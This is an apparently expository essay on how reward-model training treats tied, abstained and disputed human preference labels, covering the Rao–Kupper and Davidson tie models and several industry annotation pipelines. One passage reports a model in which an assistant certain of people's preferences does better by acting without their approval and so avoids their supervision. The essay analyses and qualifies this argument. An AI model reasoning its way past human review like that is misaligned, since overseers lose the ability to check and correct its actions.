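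But removing the abstain button doesn't make careless annotators more careful. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds an annotator's level of commitment to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the choices of a less committed annotator depend less on the quality of the answers. Without the button, such an annotator picks winners almost at random, and the developer can't tell those votes from real preferences. A careless abstention at least adds no false winner. This argument doesn't apply to annotators who would have made an effort if the button hadn't been there.

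In the kidney survey's second study, 18 of 150 people (12%) failed attention checks when they could flip a coin, compared with 21 of 153 (14%) when they couldn't. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people failed only if they gave the kidney to a patient who had already died, so someone who flipped a coin on every pair would have passed.

The pattern of flips is better evidence. In the first study, between 7 and 35 of the 62 participants flipped, depending on the pair. People pressing the button without reading would have flipped about equally often on every pair. In the second study, random answering best explained the responses of only one of the 106 people who ever flipped. Most participants were evidently paying attention to the patients, but some may have flipped to avoid thinking about the harder pairs.

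The food tests suggest that people can also abstain too rarely, since most participants named a favourite between two cups of the same juice. How often people use the abstain button probably depends on its wording, the pay and whether anyone checks their work.

Developers can check whether annotators are reading the answers by mixing in pairs in which one answer is plainly better. An annotator who abstains on those is probably not reading. Developers could also ask for a one-sentence reason for each abstention, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* did for its choices, so that abstaining takes as much work as picking a winner.

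## The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models of ties

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties, and counting a tie as half a win for each side works around this without modeling them. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper in 1967, and Roger Davidson in 1970, published models that give ties their own probability. Both models keep a single score per answer and add one parameter that controls how common ties are. Researchers have since applied them to sports results, surveys and Arena votes, and have based training losses for language models on them.

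### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper's model treats a comparison as an imperfect act of perception. Write $m$ for the reward margin, $r(A) - r(B)$. The annotator senses this margin plus some random error:

$$\text{sensed difference} = m + \text{error}$$

The error follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and centred on zero. If the annotator picks A whenever the sensed difference is above zero, the chance of picking A is $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Bradley (1982) reports in the survey *Paired Comparisons* that using a normal distribution instead gives very similar results.

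But some judges, in a remark of Rao and Kupper's that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote, "may not be able to express any real preference" because their perception isn't sharp enough. Rao and Kupper therefore added a tie threshold, $\alpha$. The annotator picks A if the sensed difference is above $\alpha$, picks B if it is below $-\alpha$, and reports a tie if it falls in between. To win, A now has to clear a bar that is $\alpha$ higher than before, so its chance of winning is the Bradley–Terry formula with the margin reduced by $\alpha$:

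$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m - \alpha)}}$$

The formulas are easier to compare if each score becomes a positive "strength". Let $a = e^{r(A)}$, $b = e^{r(B)}$ and $\nu = e^{\alpha}$. Then $e^{-(m-\alpha)}$ equals $\nu b / a$, and the two chances of winning are

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{a}{a + \nu b} \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{b}{b + \nu a}$$

The tie gets whatever probability remains. Subtracting both fractions from 1 gives

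$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,ab}{(a + \nu b)(b + \nu a)}$$

When the threshold is zero, $\alpha = 0$ and $\nu = 1$, so ties have probability zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) uses the same three regions for tournament results and estimates a threshold of zero for tournaments without ties.

A threshold solves the problem of the three essay drafts, where a reader has no preference between neighbouring drafts but prefers the third to the first. If the drafts score 0, 1 and 2, the threshold is 1.1 and there is no random error, neighbouring drafts tie and the third beats the first. Tied answers can have different scores in this model, as long as the scores are close.

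### Davidson's fixed odds

Davidson began with a rule about choice instead of a theory of perception. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options should equal the ratio of their strengths, whatever else is on offer. If people choose tea over coffee twice as often, adding juice to the menu may take customers from both, but it should leave tea twice as popular as coffee. Applied to annotation, the rule implies that adding a "tie" button shouldn't change the odds between A and B:

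$$\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \frac{a}{b}$$

Davidson also wanted ties to be common when both answers have a real chance of winning and rare when one of them is almost sure to lose. He therefore made the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu \sqrt{P(A \text{ wins}) \times P(B \text{ wins})}$$

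These two requirements determine the whole model. By Luce's rule, the win probabilities must be $ca$ and $cb$ for some number $c$. The tie probability is then $2\nu c\sqrt{ab}$. All three must add up to 1, so $c = 1/(a + b + 2\nu\sqrt{ab})$, and

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{a}{a + b + 2\nu\sqrt{ab}} \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{b}{a + b + 2\nu\sqrt{ab}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{ab}}{a + b + 2\nu\sqrt{ab}}$$

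Setting $\nu$ to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. (Some papers write $\nu$ where these formulas have $2\nu$, so their values of $\nu$ are twice as large.) Firth and Kosmidis (2019) note that Davidson's extension allows ties without violating Luce's axiom. An example shows that Rao and Kupper's extension violates it.

### The two models at the same margins

Chen, Yang and colleagues set $\nu$ to 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and to 1 in Davidson's so that two equally good answers tie half the time in both. A $\nu$ of 3 means a tie threshold of about 1.1. The table gives the resulting probabilities, rounded to two places.

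| Model | Margin | A wins | Tie | B wins | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| Rao–Kupper | 3 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 53 |
| Davidson | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Davidson | 1 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| Davidson | 3 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 20 |

At a margin of 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 73% chance of winning and B a 27% chance, so the odds are $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Davidson's model keeps those odds because it turns the same share of each answer's wins, 47%, into ties. If annotators judged every tied pair again until they named a winner, A would still win 73% of the time.

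Rao and Kupper's threshold raises the odds to 4.4 because it turns narrow wins into ties, and most wins by B, the weaker answer, are narrow. At this margin 59% of B's wins become ties, compared with 35% of A's. A stricter threshold would raise the odds further, towards a limit of $e^2$, or 7.4. Two annotators with identical scores but different thresholds would therefore pick A over B at different rates, even among the pairs on which each named a winner.

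The kidney survey gives a rough test of Luce's rule if we treat a coin flip as a tie. In the group that had to pick a patient, the odds in favour of the majority patient were 5.0. In the group that could ask for a coin flip, the odds were 7.9 among the votes for a patient. Davidson's model predicts the same odds in both groups, while Rao and Kupper's predicts higher odds in the second. If we treat all the second group's votes as votes on one pair, the fitted margin is 2.06 under Davidson's model and 1.48 under Rao and Kupper's, which is closer to the 1.62 from the forced votes.

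This is weak evidence for the threshold model. The two groups contained different people, and the totals combine 15 pairs. If people flipped mostly on close pairs, the combined odds would rise even if Luce's rule held on every pair. On the pair with the most flips, the odds fell from 9 to 4.4, which neither model predicts, though only 27 people in the second group named a winner there.

The assumption that equal answers tie half the time also needs checking. In Rao and Kupper's model the tie probability at equal scores is $(\nu - 1)/(\nu + 1)$, and in Davidson's it is $\nu/(1 + \nu)$, so $\nu$ can be calculated directly from the tie rate on identical pairs. The grapefruit-juice study's "no preference" rate of 24% among Americans gives a $\nu$ of about 1.6 in the Rao–Kupper model and 0.3 in Davidson's. The Japanese rate of 9% gives 1.2 and 0.1. These are all well below the values that a 50%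 tie rate implies, which are 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, though $\nu$ may be higher for text.

### How far a tie moves the scores

Counting a tie as half a win implies a model of ties, as Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) show in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*. Let $p$ be the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B. The half-win rule fits the scores exactly as if A won with probability $p^2$, B won with probability $(1-p)^2$, and they tied with probability $2p(1-p)$. These would be the probabilities if each vote consisted of two independent hidden votes, with a tie whenever they split.

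These are Davidson's probabilities with $\nu = 1$ and every margin doubled. The half-win rule therefore makes the same assumption, that evenly matched opponents tie half the time. Under this rule, even an opponent 200 rating points behind, with an expected score of 0.24, should tie 36% of the time. On Arena, only about a fifth of votes are ties.

An example in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) shows the doubling. If one player beats another 48 times and loses 24 times, with no draws, the strength ratio is 2. If the player instead wins 32 games, loses 8 and draws 32, counting draws as half wins still gives a score of 48 to 24 and a ratio of 2. Davidson's model, fitted to these games alone, gives a ratio of 32 to 8, or 4, which doubles the reward margin because the margin is the logarithm of the ratio.

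Davidson's model would give the same ratio of 4 for any number of draws, because $\nu$ can be chosen to match any share of draws when there is only one pair to fit. The table extends Edwards's example to answers A and B, and shows the margin each method fits when A has 32 wins, B has 8, and the number of ties varies.

| Ties | Tie as half a win | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
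| 32 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| 320 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 1.39 |

If each tie counts as half a win for each response, enough ties can shrink the margin between the two responses almost to nothing. In the Rao–Kupper model, ties can shrink the margin by at most half if the pair has its own threshold.

Edwards considers Davidson's result a flaw, following an earlier objection by the statistician H. A. David. A score of 15 wins to 4 suggests a clear difference in strength, but less so if the players also drew a great many games, because then neither could beat the other most of the time. Edwards recommends estimating the strengths first, then using them to estimate how prone the players are to draw, so that the tie parameter can't affect the strengths. This method agrees with the practice of counting draws as half wins.

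Whether ignoring ties is a flaw depends on why people report them. In chess, a draw shows that neither player could win. On Arena, predictions improved when Tang and colleagues stopped updating ratings after draws, which suggests that those ties contained little information about which model was stronger. When an annotator finds two answers equally good, Edwards's objection is right, because the tie is direct evidence that their scores should be close.

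### Ties as evidence of near-equality

A reward model can't normally give each pair of answers its own tie parameter, because most pairs get only a few votes. All pairs therefore share one value of $\nu$, and every tie then affects the scores, including in Davidson's model. Edwards points out that when all competitors meet equally often, Davidson's model ranks them in the same order as their total scores with ties counted as half wins.

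With $\nu$ fixed, both models treat a tie as evidence for a margin closer to zero, whatever the annotator's reason for reporting it, because they make a tie most likely at a margin of zero. Suppose a developer thinks that a pair's margin is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and an annotator then reports a tie. Using the probabilities from the earlier table, the developer should now be 81% sure that the margin is 0 under the Rao–Kupper model, and 63% sure under Davidson's.

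Researchers assume, before seeing any data, that a draw is most likely when the two ratings are equal. Szczecinski and Djebbi require this of any model of draws, and also require the chance of a draw to fall as the ratings move apart. Fitting the model to data can determine how common ties are, but not where their probability peaks.

The assumption suits the kind of tie that Rao and Kupper had in mind. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes the threshold as reflecting a judge's inability to tell two items apart. That fits an annotator who overlooks one smoother sentence in two pages of text, but not the annotator torn between the blunt and the kind answer to the short-story writer, who sees the difference clearly and can't decide which answer is better. If the torn annotator presses "tie", both models still move the two scores closer together, as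 if the answers were interchangeable.

The wording of the options can make the labels fit the model better. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (Seymour and Hernandez, 2024) uses the Rao–Kupper model to map the risk of female genital mutilation in South Yorkshire. Safeguarding professionals compared pairs of local areas that they knew. They could choose the area with the higher risk, say that the risks were about equal, or skip the pair. Of 877 recorded comparisons, 122 (14%) were ties. The model covers only wins and ties, so a judge who had no idea could skip a pair without making the two areas look similar in risk. By contrast, Agresti (1992) treats "no preference" and "tie" as one response when describing Rao and Kupper's extra outcome, and many annotation screens also merge them.

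Both models can still fit poorly when annotators have separate buttons, because the chance of a tie depends only on the margin. Two excellent answers are therefore as likely to tie as two terrible ones with the same gap. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) builds a model for chess in which stronger pairs of players can be more likely to draw, and notes that people rarely adopt standard models with ties because they fit real data poorly. In the kidney survey, many people similarly seemed to ask for a coin flip because both patients had high value.

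A single scale can also fail to describe wins. Bradley found that the Bradley–Terry model usually fitted data from food tests and consumer research. When it didn't, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and this could sway any comparison that included them. An unrequested safety warning in a chatbot answer might have the same effect. Some annotators would judge the answer by the warning and others by the rest of the text, and no single score could describe both groups' preferences.

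### A separate tie term for each pair

One response to poor fit is to let $\nu$ vary. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, did this for 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes, which probably means that "both bad" votes were left out. The votes covered 3,455 pairs of chatbots, and a free tie parameter for each would have invited overfitting. Ameli and colleagues instead built each pair's parameter from contributions by its two chatbots, which they call a factored tie model:

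$$\log \nu_{ij} = g_i \cdot \varphi_j + g_j \cdot \varphi_i$$

$g_i$ is a short list of numbers that the model learns for chatbot $i$. The list $\varphi_j$ contains fixed weights for chatbot $j$, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the Rao–Kupper version, $\log \nu_{ij}$ is the tie threshold specific to chatbots $i$ and $j$. Longer lists can capture more complicated patterns of ties.

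Ameli and colleagues compared 30 configurations: six based on Bradley–Terry, twelve on Rao–Kupper and twelve on Davidson. Some allowed for correlations between chatbots, but the next table covers versions that did not. It shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, with more weight on pairs that received more votes. For the last column, they fitted each model to 90% of the data and tested it on the rest.

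| Model | Learned tie numbers | Error, all data used for fitting | Error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Rao–Kupper | 10 per chatbot | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Rao–Kupper | 20 per chatbot | 16.8 | 66.4 |
| Davidson | One for all pairs | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| Davidson | 10 per chatbot | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| Davidson | 20 per chatbot | 17.2 | 73.4 |

Giving each chatbot a list of ten numbers cut the held-out error by more than half. Lists of twenty fit the known data even better but predicted held-out ties about as badly as the original models did, because of overfitting. The improvement with the shorter lists shows that some pairs of chatbots tie much more often than expected from their ratings alone.

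The gain for single votes is tiny. With one shared parameter, the Rao–Kupper model gave the vote that occurred an average probability of 36.4% (a geometric mean), which rose to 36.6% with ten numbers per chatbot. Knowing which two chatbots are competing helps little in predicting how one visitor will judge one pair of answers, so predicting the totals better improves predictions of single votes only slightly.

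The gain over counting ties as half wins is harder to measure. The half-win model has a lower average loss, 0.66 against about 1.01, but it predicts only two outcomes instead of three, and Ameli and colleagues say that comparing these losses isn't meaningful. The half-win model predicted wins in held-out data almost as well, with a typical error of 27.4 against 26.3 for the Rao–Kupper version with ten numbers per chatbot. The factored model adds a usable prediction of ties but hardly changes the rankings, since any two of the 30 configurations put at least 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order.

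### What a better fit leaves open

Pair-specific terms loosen the link between ties and closeness. If two chatbots tie often, the model can raise their $\nu$ and leave their scores far apart, but a tie then contributes less to the scores. In the extreme case, where every pair has its own free parameter, Davidson's model estimates a pair's margin from its wins alone, as in the example of 32 wins to 8. If the pair has one vote and it is a tie, a large enough $\nu$ fits that vote perfectly at any margin, so the tie gives no information about which answer is better. With a shared parameter, the same tie would be evidence that the answers are nearly equal. The factored model lies between these two cases, and within each pair it still makes a tie most likely at equal scores.

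Applying this to reward models would also require terms for answers instead of chatbots. A developer could train a network to predict $\nu$ from the prompt and the two answers, so that similar pairs share information. The network might learn that requests for feedback on fiction produce many ties, but not whether the annotators were torn, indifferent or bored.

We can't answer that question from the learned numbers in Ameli and colleagues' model either. The fixed weights $\varphi$ come from a cosine formula applied to each chatbot's position in a list. They are mathematically convenient but don't represent anything such as topic, style or difficulty. A high tie term for a pair means only that the pair ties more often than its scores would predict.

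Annotators can produce the same votes for different reasons, and neither more data nor a more flexible formula would tell those reasons apart. Suppose 100 annotators compare two near-copies of an answer. Fifty press "tie" because they find the copies equally good, and the rest split 25 to 25. Another 100 compare a blunt answer with a kind one and give the same counts, but the fifty who press "tie" do so because they can't rank the answers. Rao and Kupper's model fits both sets exactly with a margin of 0 and a $\nu$ of 3, and Davidson's does so with a margin of 0 and a $\nu$ of 2. No measure of fit can separate the two groups, because their data are identical. A developer would need different data, such as a fourth label for pairs that can't be ranked, or a second vote after a small improvement to one of the answers.

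## How training pipelines drop or merge these labels

Christiano and colleagues already had a fourth label of this kind in 2017, the "can't tell" button for pairs of video clips. The paper turns each response into a training target made of two weights, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, which add up to 1. If the contractor preferred clip A, A gets the full weight. If the clips were equally good, each gets half, which makes the target a soft label. If the contractor couldn't compare the clips, the pair never enters the database. Each recorded pair contributes

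$$\text{loss} = -\mu_A \log P(A \text{ beats } B) - \mu_B \log P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

With half weights, this is the loss Arena uses for a tie. The "tie" button therefore pulled the two clips' scores together, while the "can't tell" button had no effect on them. The interface roughly separated indifference from incomparability, but of these two labels, training used only indifference.

Both choices made sense for short video clips. Points are rare in some Atari games, so two clips often earn none. When a program stood in for the human judges, it reported those pairs as ties, and Christiano and colleagues note that ties still gave the reward model useful information as long as they weren't too common. But when a pendulum has left the screen, annotators have nothing to rank. With text, an annotator who can't compare two chatbot answers has usually still been able to read both.

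### Forced choices and strength scales

Meta's pipelines for its Llama models have no tie option. In *Llama 2* (2023), annotators picked the better response and then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label covers both annotators who see almost no difference and those who see a large difference but can't tell which response is better.

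Meta used these ratings in training by subtracting a number $m$ from the reward margin, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m)}}$$

If $m$ is 1, a pair whose preferred answer already leads by 1 has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 when $m$ is 0, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. For "negligibly better / unsure", $m$ was 0, which made an unsure vote count as an ordinary win. Adding $m$ improved accuracy on clearly different answers, but larger values of $m$ reduced accuracy on similar ones.

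*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) drops the margin term from the reward model's loss because its benefit shrank as the data grew. Annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, the weakest level being "marginally better". Meta trained both its reward model and its DPO models only on pairs with one of the two strongest ratings, and discarded the rest because the responses were too similar. The discarded pairs would have included real but mild preferences, as well as forced choices by annotators who were indifferent or torn.

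Llama 3's annotators could also improve the answer they preferred, which gave Meta a third answer ranked above the other two. When they compared two messages in which the model used tools such as a search engine, and both had major problems, they edited one of them. Editing produces an example of an acceptable answer where the annotator might otherwise have voted "both bad", but it takes the annotator more work.

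Most developers keep less information from the ratings than Meta did. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer, and there is no standard way to use the strength of a preference.

### Averaging and filtering in HelpSteer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are unusually well documented. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to judge each pair on a scale with no zero, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Annotators could also choose "Neither response is valid" or skip a task they couldn't rate effectively, and a skip left the pair with one fewer vote.

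To combine the votes, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar scores for each pair and rounded their average to a whole number. They then removed the 10% of pairs whose three scores still differed by more than 2, followed by the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original set.

Annotators could not report a tie. A final score of 0 almost always means that three of them had slight preferences and split two to one. The first filter allows scores to differ by no more than 2, and scores with opposite signs meet that limit only if they are −1 and 1. A disputed pair that passes must therefore have scores such as −1, −1 and 1, which average −0.33 and are rounded to 0. A majority vote would have named the first response the winner.

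The second filter therefore removes every dispute that the first one missed, so the retained scores for each training pair all favour the same answer. This helps explain why agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 before filtering to 0.843 and then 0.878, even though the annotators themselves hadn't become more consistent. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

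Strong disagreement can also disappear because the published rule keeps only the three most similar scores. If two of five annotators give a pair −3 and the other three give it 3, the pair enters the training data as a unanimous, strong preference for the second response. If only four people had judged the pair and split evenly, the first filter would have removed it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, with 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators, follows the same procedure. A single "Neither response is valid" vote removes a pair, even if all the other annotators agreed on a winner. NVIDIA publishes the pairs with an overall score of 0 but doesn't train reward models on them. Anyone who treats those pairs as ties will be training on mild disagreements.

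The annotation guidelines also instruct people who see a tie to "slightly prefer the shorter one". An annotator who follows this advice reports a preference for brevity that they may not have. The reward model receives the same label whether the annotator saw a tie or thought the longer answer rambled.

### Skywork and the reuse of public data

Many developers train on preference data that others collected, so their data lacks any labels the collectors left out. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 kinds of public source. Each pair came with a chosen and a rejected answer, so any ties or abstentions were already lost.

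People first checked a small part of the data, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. For most of the data, automatic checks compared the recorded winner with labels from reward models and language models. In one check, a pair passed if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked pairs and with at least one other model. The final set contains 26 million pairs.

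In the first stage, language models also rated how controversial each pair was. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the ratings to find varied examples and to guide annotators, but trained the reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't account for controversiality. Their listed contributions include the release of eight reward models but not of the pairs.

They also reversed the labels on some of the pairs they had rejected and added these to the training data, which raised the average benchmark score of their 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the label corrects a mistake if the recorded winner calls Jacob Zuma the current president of South Africa. But if someone preferred the kind answer given to the short-story writer and the automatic judges preferred the blunt one, the reversed label records the opposite of what that person preferred.

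The table summarizes these practices.

| Signal | Usual treatment | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | No button, so the annotator names a winner; in the 2017 rule, half a win each | Without a button, that the annotator saw no winner; with a soft label, the reason for the tie |
| Slight preference | Discarded (Llama 3) or counted as a full win | Small improvements, or how small they were |
| "Both bad" vote | Pair removed (HelpSteer3) | That both answers failed, and which was less bad |
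| Abstention | No vote recorded | That someone tried to compare the answers and couldn't, and why |
| Opposed verdicts | Averaged, outvoted or removed | That there are two camps, and how strongly each feels |

### Three pairs and ten annotators

Suppose ten annotators judge three pairs of answers. All ten mark the first pair as a tie. On the second, five strongly prefer A and five strongly prefer B. All ten abstain on the third.

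Under the 2017 rule, each tie on the first pair counts as half a win for A and half for B, which adds up to five wins each. The second pair also has five wins each. For both pairs the total loss is

$$-5 \log P(A \text{ beats } B) - 5 \log P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

The first two pairs both have an average target of 0.5 and the same loss at every margin. A reward model trained on these labels therefore cannot learn that everyone was content with either answer in the first pair, while half the annotators strongly objected to each answer in the second. The third pair contributes nothing to training.

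A developer who filters the data instead would remove the first pair from the training set because its answers are too similar, the second because annotators disagree, and the third because it has no votes.

Forcing a choice changes the result for the first pair. If the ten annotators consider it a tie but follow HelpSteer3's advice, they will all mark the shorter answer as slightly better. The filters will keep this pair because the annotators agree, whereas they may drop a pair on which annotators have real but mixed slight preferences.

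The reward model still ranks the answers in a removed pair, using what it learned from other pairs. If annotators preferred the politer answer in most of the remaining pairs, the kind answer to the short-story writer will probably get the higher score, even though nobody decided that kindness should outweigh accuracy in that case.

### Reasons to force and filter

Developers have good reasons for these practices, including the cost of annotation. A tie takes as long to collect as a winner but gives less information about which answer to prefer, and abstentions may leave a developer with nothing to train on. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look for small differences instead of "sitting on the fence".

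As evidence of such differences, they report that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating. But keeping only the three most similar votes can easily produce consistency by chance. If each annotator flipped a coin to decide which response was "slightly better", all three retained votes would agree 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four, and 100% with five. Without knowing how many annotators rated each of these pairs, we can't conclude from the 45.5% figure that the preferences were real.

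Filtering also removes noisy votes. When two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the lower-scoring answer will win 47.5% of forced choices, so the votes are nearly random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested similar pairs by replacing human annotators with a strong reward model, which scored ten answers per prompt and compared the two in the middle of the ranking. Reward models trained on these comparisons often failed to help select better answers. The simulated annotator always had to name a winner, so the result counts against forcing votes on close pairs but doesn't show that labelling them as ties would do harm.

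Skywork's results provide stronger evidence for cleaning data in general. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the initial reward model, while adding checked pairs did. In another experiment, careful human checking with search tools raised the average score from 71.0 to 74.2, but the score reached only 71.4 when annotators saw just the conversation and the two answers. Checking corrects factual mistakes as well as removing disputed pairs, so these experiments don't show how much of the gain came from removing those pairs.

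Training only on winners hasn't obviously made Skywork's models bad at recognizing ties. RewardBench v2, a test for reward models, has a category for questions with several equally good answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 81.2 there, behind the best model's 90.6, despite having a higher overall score. The better model was much larger, though, and size matters a great deal in this category: Skywork's Qwen versions rose from 34.0 to 72.9 as they grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. (Whether adding tied pairs to the training data improves a reward model is a separate question.)

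A chatbot has to give one reply, even when people disagree about whether feedback on a short story should be blunt or kind, and a single score is a convenient way to choose it. That is a good reason to decide on a trade-off, but a weaker reason to delete the record of disagreement, especially when disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds it on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset.

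### Does forced choice make rational people look irrational?

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues objected to forced choice on more basic grounds, calling current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". They assume that a person can judge options by several standards at once. Suppose an annotator judges the two answers to the short-story writer on accuracy and kindness. Let $d_1$ be the blunt answer's lead in accuracy and $d_2$ its lead in kindness, which is negative. The annotator finds the two answers incomparable because each standard favours a different one.

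If the screen demands a winner, the annotator gives accuracy a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, gives kindness the rest, and picks the blunt answer if $w d_1 + (1-w) d_2$ is above zero. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the weight varies a little each time, around a usual value $t$ with a standard deviation of about $\tau$. They show that

$$P(\text{blunt answer wins}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t d_1 + (1-t) d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

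where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For example, let the blunt answer lead by 2 in accuracy and trail by 2 in kindness, with a usual weight of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The annotator picks the blunt answer whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens about 69% of the time. If the same pair comes back later, the annotator will reverse the verdict about 43% of the time.

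A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would score the blunt answer 0.8 higher and treat the other 31% of votes as errors, even though the annotator's judgments of accuracy and kindness never changed. The annotator would always pick an answer that was better by 0.2 on both standards, although its average lead would be the same as the blunt answer's.

Benavoli and colleagues extend the objection from reward scores to an assistant that can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or let a person decide. Suppose the assistant is certain that its proposal is worth 1 to the person and that doing nothing is worth 0. If the person would approve the proposal only 69% of the time, letting them decide is worth 0.69 on average, so the assistant does better by acting without asking. They conclude that a system that is certain what people want will avoid supervision by anyone who seems to make mistakes,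 including rational people who had to choose between incomparable options.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to real pipelines only as far as its assumptions hold. The first assumption, that annotators always have to choose, is roughly true of the Llama pipelines but not of HelpSteer, where annotators could skip a pair. If torn annotators skip, they produce no reversals and don't look irrational, but the data then contain no sign of them.

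The second assumption is that a torn person has several standards and a usual way of weighing them, which is already close to an overall ranking. In the example, the annotator leans towards accuracy, and the fitted lead of 0.8 reflects this correctly, if crudely. Someone with no usual way of weighing their standards would be a clearer case of incomparability, but the formula doesn't describe them.

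The third is that the weight changes from one choice to the next. If a torn annotator always settles hard cases the same way, such as by picking the shorter answer, their votes will be perfectly consistent, so they will look fully rational and the incomparability will be invisible. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of making forced choices also produce reversals, but a fixed rule doesn't. The reversals in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest could also have other causes.

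Most pipelines would also miss such reversals, because each annotator judges a pair only once. If several HelpSteer annotators were torn between two responses, their split votes would look like ordinary disagreement, and the filters might remove the pair.

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an assistant that is certain of a person's preferences has the same reason to act alone whether the person can't compare the options or is merely tired or careless, so the conclusion about supervision doesn't depend on incomparability either. Letting annotators say that they can't compare two answers would prevent some false votes but not ordinary mistakes. The assistant would still need to allow for being wrong about what the person wants.

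## Training on tied pairs

Developers can train on ties instead of dropping them. In 2024 several research groups gave ties their own term in the training loss and reported better results than with ordinary training. But nearly all the ties in their experiments were pairs with almost equal automatic scores, so the results may not carry over to ties marked by people who were torn between the two responses.

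### How a tie moves the margin

Chen, Yang and colleagues built two versions of DPO, one on the Rao–Kupper model and one on Davidson's. The loss for each pair is the negative log probability of the recorded label, win or tie, under the corresponding model. Training lowers this loss by changing the reward margin.

A recorded win for A always pushes the margin up. In the Rao–Kupper version, the size of the push is 1 minus the predicted chance that A wins. For a recorded tie, the gradient simplifies to

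$$\text{push from a tie} = P(B \text{ wins}) - P(A \text{ wins})$$

If A is ahead, this number is negative and the margin falls, while if B is ahead, the margin rises. At a margin of zero, the two chances are equal and the tie has no effect.

Davidson's version works the same way, but the push from a tie is half the difference between its two win probabilities. The table compares the pushes when equally good answers tie half the time, as Chen, Yang and colleagues assumed. (In DPO, the same constant multiplies every entry.)

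| Label and rule | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win for A, Bradley–Terry | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Win for A, Rao–Kupper | +0.75 | +0.52 | +0.13 |
| Win for A, Davidson | +0.50 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Tie, counted as half a win each | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| Tie, Rao–Kupper | 0 | −0.37 | −0.85 |
| Tie, Davidson | 0 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

DPO measures each answer's score relative to the starting model, so a zero margin between two answers means that training hasn't changed the ratio of their probabilities. If the starting model was ten times as likely to write the kind answer as the blunt one, the trained model still is. Training on ties therefore keeps the model close to the starting model, rather than making it write both answers equally often.

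### Constructed ties in translation and summarization

Chen, Yang and colleagues had no human-labeled ties, so they constructed some. For Chinese–English translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic measure BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. They used the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair.

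People had already picked a winner in every pair of summaries of online posts. The researchers trained an ordinary DPO model on all these pairs and then, for each post, relabelled the pair with the smallest reward margin as a tie.

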